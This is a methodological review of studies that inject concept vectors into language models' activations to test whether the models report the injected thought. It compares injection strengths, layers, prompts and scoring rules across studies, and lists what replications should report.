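| Study and model | Vector | Layers | Strength | Tokens steered | Prompt | Scoring rule | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
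| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*: Claude Opus 4.1 | Difference, raw | One, about two-thirds deep | 2 | "Trial 1" to end of reply | Original | Strict criterion | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: Gemma 3 27B | Difference, raw | 37 of 62 | 4 | Through the reply | Original | Claim of detection; garbled replies fail | 38.2% | 0% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues: Gemma 3 27B with a grey image | Difference, relative | 37 of 62 | 0.2 | Reply only | Form with three fields | "Yes" in the form | 44.7% | 3 of 972 |
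| *Can LLMs Introspect?*: Gemma 3 27B | Difference, unit | One | Up to 8 | Question only | Two possible answers | Answer chosen | 10.9% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B | Difference, raw | One, best at L30 | 3.5 to 6 | "Trial 1" to end of reply | Original | Claim of detection; garbled replies left out | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B | Difference, raw | One, best at L30 | 7 to 10 | "Trial 1" to end of reply | Original | Claim of detection; garbled replies left out | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
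| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | – | 84 of 126 | 5 to 18 | – | Original and one other | Strict criterion | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| *Latent Introspection*: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Principal component | 21 to 42 together | 20 | First turn only | Question plus document | Probability of "yes" | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Hahami and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B | Difference, unit | 0 | 5 | One sentence | Yes-or-no question about that sentence | Any shift toward "yes" | 97.3% | Same shift on factual questions |
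| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*: Gemma 3 12B | Difference, relative | First | 3 to 6 | One word of ten | Which word, or "none" | Right position | 66.0% | 12.2% |

The detection column mixes several measures. Claude's 20% and Llama 3.1 405B's zero count only trials in which the model both claimed to detect an injection and named the injected concept correctly. Llama 3.1 8B's 97.3% counts every trial in which the injection made "yes" more likely, even if "yes" remained unlikely. Chance on that measure would be 50%.

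### Why strengths are not comparable

The injection strength α is only a multiplier. How much an injection disturbs the model also depends on the length of the concept vector, ‖v‖, and on the length of the activation before the injection, ‖h‖:

relative strength = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

A relative strength of 0.2 adds a vector one-fifth as long as the activation.

The lengths of the concept vectors and the activations both change from layer to layer. In Gemma 3 27B, raw concept vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, according to Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. Suppose the activations only double over the same layers. The lengths below are invented, but they keep the twentyfold growth.

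| | Layer 21 | Layer 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the concept vector | 100 | 2,000 |
| Length of the activation | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Length of the injection at α = 4 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Relative strength | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Gemma usually missed injections at a relative strength of 0.1, and strengths of 0.4 or more could make it break the required answer format. With these lengths, α = 4 would be a weak injection at layer 21 but could disrupt the model's answers at layer 41. A researcher who tried only α = 4 might conclude that neither layer supports detection. If the activations had also grown twentyfold, the relative strength would have stayed the same.

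Scaling vectors to length 1 keeps them from growing with depth, but the activations they are added to still grow. Hahami and colleagues used unit vectors and the same strengths, 1 to 5, at every layer they tested in Llama 3.1 8B, so their later injections were probably weaker relative to the activations. At strength 5, the share of trials with a shift toward "yes" fell from 97.3% at layer 0 to 70.1% at layer 4 and 51.3% at layer 16. Depth, weaker injections or both could explain this fall. In their test with ten sentences, they went up to strength 20 and still found nothing in later layers. Weak injection is therefore a less likely explanation for that result, though confirming this would require the activation lengths.

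Relative strength puts injections on one scale, but equal strengths don't have equal effects. The best relative strength in the image study was 0.2 for Gemma 3 27B and 1.3 for Qwen3.5-35B. Direction matters too, since random noise of the same length had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in most conditions.

Injecting at several layers complicates the comparison further. *Latent Introspection* adds a vector at each of 22 layers. If the vectors were equally long, their sum would be 22 times as long as a single vector if they all pointed the same way, and √22 (about 4.7) times as long if they were all at right angles to each other. The real figure is probably in between, and the layers themselves may remove part of what is added. Even with the same method, the researchers used strengths of 20, 10 and 2.5 for three different models.

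### Choices that a study varied alone

**Depth.** Using the same raw strength at different layers changes the relative strength as well as the depth. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues avoided this by testing the same relative strengths at seven depths. Gemma never both reported a thought and named it correctly at layer 21. Its success rate reached 16% by layer 29 and peaked at 38% at layer 37. Depth therefore affects the result even when relative strength is controlled for.

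The best injection depth also depends on what is measured. In the same model, Macar and colleagues found that detection was highest in the middle layers. When they began the model's answer with a claim of detection, the model named the concept more often as they moved the injection toward the last layers. A study that chooses its layer by detection rate will therefore tend to inject earlier than one that chooses by how often the model names the concept.

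**Steering during the reply.** When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt instead of continuing through the reply, Qwen3-235B claimed detection about as often but mentioned the right concept less often. This drop was clear only when they steered at layer 50 or deeper, and was not significant at layers 20 to 40.

The image study did the reverse, injecting only during the reply so that Gemma processed the question without interference. The researchers also tried injecting from the question onward and reached the same conclusions.

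**Prompt wording.** Small changes can remove the effect completely. The standard prompt in the image study says that an injected thought "is separate from the image you are shown", and it asks what the model sees before asking about a thought. The researchers changed each of these features on its own:

| Prompt | Reports and names the thought, without claiming to see it |
|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% |
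| Without the sentence about separation | 10.0% |
| Asks about the thought first | 0% |

None of these versions caused a false alarm in 62 trials without an injection. An introduction adapted from Lindsey's also brought the success rate to about zero. In 52% of the trials with that introduction, Gemma instead claimed to see the injected concept in the grey image.

Gemma scored zero when asked about the thought first, but it may still have had information about the injection. The researchers found a direction in layer 45 that makes Gemma more likely to report a thought. When they added it with the same prompt, Gemma succeeded in 38.7% of trials and gave one false alarm in 12. With the standard prompt, adding the direction mainly caused false alarms, which occurred in 83% of control trials. A null result with one wording may therefore be a failure to report the injection, and a correction that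 works for one prompt may cause false alarms with another.

More exposure to the injection didn't help. When the researchers made Gemma write 2, 6 or 11 tokens under injection before answering the question about the thought, it still succeeded only 0.7% of the time.

The answer format can affect the result as much as the question does. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* labelled ten words with the digits 0 to 9, either in order or shuffled. Shuffling the digits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at locating an injection from 71.6% to 35.7%. It also raised the false positive rate, the share of trials without an injection in which the model failed to answer "none", from 30% to 87%.

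The same wording can also affect models differently. The explanatory document in *Latent Introspection* helped one model and ruined the result in another. No wording is neutral, so a replication cannot measure a model's ability independently of the prompt.

The result also depends on which concept is injected. When Lindsey kept the layer and strength fixed, Opus 4.1's success rate varied with the type of word. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found that a linear function of the concept vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in detection rates across 500 concepts.

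Collecting more replies per concept doesn't make up for testing too few concepts, because replies about the same concept tend to succeed or fail together. The image study collected five replies for each of 150 concepts at temperature 1 and found a success rate of 32.1%, with a 95% interval from 26.0% to 39.2%. If all 750 replies were independent, the interval would run only from about 29% to 35%. By this measure, the 750 replies gave as much information as about 190 independent ones, and the problem is much worse for a study of two concepts.

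**Temperature.** Temperature made little difference to the averages in that study. Gemma detected 45.2% of injections at temperature 1 and 44.7% without random sampling, with success rates of 32.1% and 34.7%. But at temperature 1, it succeeded at least once in five attempts for 70 of the 150 concepts, or 47%. A study that counts a concept as recognised after one success will therefore report a much higher rate from the same replies.

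The scoring method affected Gemma's success rate much less than the prompt did. Gemma succeeded in 31.3% of trials when the researchers required the exact word, in 32.0% and 33.3% according to two AI judges, and in 34.7% when the researchers accepted the closest match in meaning. The gap could be larger with a more permissive judge or longer replies. Lederman and Mahowald describe their own judge as "sometimes overly permissive" and searched for the exact word in their timing experiment.

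### Choices that differ only between studies

No study in the table compares injecting at one layer with injecting across a band of layers at the same total strength. vgel's search for a better range in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B changed both the number of layers and their position, so the improvement could come from either. The number of injected tokens before the question is another likely cause of disagreement, but researchers have not isolated its effect. The image study tested extra tokens only with injection during the reply.

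The studies also make their vectors in more varied ways than the table's word "difference" suggests. Lindsey uses only the activation at the last token before the reply. Hahami and colleagues average the activations over every token of the prompt, and their vectors for abstract concepts come from 20 positive and 20 negative sentences. These methods can yield different directions for the same word, but the studies don't compare them on the same detection task.

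Numerical precision may explain the different results, but there is no direct evidence for this. The null result for Llama 3.1 405B came from a model run in 8-bit precision, while *Latent Introspection* used a 16-bit format. None of the studies in the table ran the same test at both precisions. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for that comparison because it is small enough to run in either format and has a known detection rate.

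Macar and colleagues injected at layer 75 of Qwen3-235B with strength 4 and found a higher detection rate than in Gemma 3 27B. Lederman and Mahowald found a rate of only 22.7% at L75 in the same model, although they left out incoherent replies, which should have raised it. The two groups used different word lists, judges and sampling temperatures, and Lederman and Mahowald averaged over five strengths. Their label L75 also may not mean layer 75. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and we can't tell from the published rates which ones did.

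### How scoring changes the result

Suppose a researcher injects 50 concepts and collects 20 replies for each, or 1,000 in total. Of these, 600 are garbled and 400 are coherent. The model claims to detect a thought in 200 of the coherent replies, an average of four for each concept. A lenient judge counts the model's answer as correct in 60 of those 200. But in 25 of the 60, the concept the model names is only loosely related to the injected one, and in another 15, the model mentions the concept before claiming to detect anything. That leaves 20 successes under a strict standard.

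| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of detection, garbled replies left out | 200 / 400 | 50% |
| Claims of detection, garbled replies count as failures | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Lenient naming, garbled replies left out | 60 / 400 | 15% |
| Strict criterion | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Concepts detected in more than half of their replies | 0 / 50 | 0% |

Lederman and Mahowald use the first and third rules, Macar and colleagues use the second for detection, and Lindsey uses the fourth. A test at temperature 0 would produce roughly the results in the last row, because the model would give only its most likely answer to each question. The same behaviour could therefore appear as detection half of the time in one paper and as a failed replication in another.

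Leaving out garbled replies is reasonable for measuring what a model reports when it can still answer, but misleading for measuring how often an injection produces a correct report. The gap between these two measures grows with injection strength because stronger injections garble more replies. If only 5% of replies are coherent, a detection rate of 50% among them is 2.5% of all trials. Lederman and Mahowald plot the share of coherent replies for each depth and strength, so readers can estimate the detection rate across all trials from the rate among coherent replies.

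Reading logits instead of collecting answers also changes what counts as a success. Before an injection, the yes–no logit gap in Hahami and colleagues' detection test was −3.96, which corresponds to a 1.9% chance of "yes". Injecting at layer 0 with strength 5 raised the gap by 3.19 on average, to −0.77, or about a 32% chance. They subtracted the starting gap before scoring, so nearly every trial counted as a detection, even though the model would typically still have answered "no" at temperature 0.

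When the whole answer is one word, a 39.9% probability of "yes" means that about 40% of answers sampled at temperature 1 will be "yes". Reading the probability takes less compute than sampling, but it cannot replace the strict criterion, which also depends on what the model writes after the first word.

Researchers also choose which tokens to count as "yes" and "no". Hahami's group uses the words in capitals, while Lederman and Mahowald add up several spellings and, for Qwen, Chinese equivalents. In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet uses "Yes" and "No" with a space in front for Mistral, and reports that the choice of spelling makes little difference to the effect.

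### Picking the best layer

Most of the rates in the table, like Claude's 20%, come from the best of many settings, so they will tend to be lower on new data. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose the best of 35 combinations of depth and strength using 50 concepts, then tested it on 100 others. Gemma's success rate fell from 38.0% on the first set to 33.0% on the second. A drop is expected, but the standard error of the difference is about eight points, so this one could easily be due to chance.

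Picking the best setting inflates the detection rate mainly when samples are small, such as Lindsey's 50 trials per setting. Lederman and Mahowald ran 4,105 trials at each depth in Qwen, so the standard error at the best depth is about one point. Picking the best of 15 depths should therefore inflate the rate by no more than a few points. They may still have picked a setting that suits their list of words, which only a test on other words can show.

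Llama's 31.7% also excludes the weak results at strengths 3 to 6. Averaging strengths 3 to 10 equally would lower it to below about 28%.

Choosing the layer on separate data doesn't prevent every kind of selection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested its chosen layer and strength on new word lists, but only with the easy concepts it had identified using the earlier lists.

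### What a replication needs to report

A replication should give enough detail for readers to rescore its results and repeat the injection:

- The exact model version, numerical precision and injection software.
- The prompts and tokens behind each concept vector, the baseline words, and whether the researchers rescaled the vector.
- The layer number together with the total number of layers. A label such as "L30" is not enough.
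- The injection strength, with the lengths of the concept vector and of the activations at that layer.
- The first and last token that received the injection, and how many tokens there were in between.
- The full prompt, including any scripted replies and the answer format, and results for at least one other wording.
- The word list, the number of replies per concept, and the results for each concept.
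- The temperature and other sampling settings, the judge model and its instructions, and the replies themselves.
- The number of injection trials, garbled replies, claims of detection, correct names and strict successes, as counts.
- The number of control trials and false positives, and the yes–no logit gaps on the detection and control questions before and after injection.
- Every combination of layer and strength that the researchers tried, and a result for the chosen one on words that played no part in the choice.
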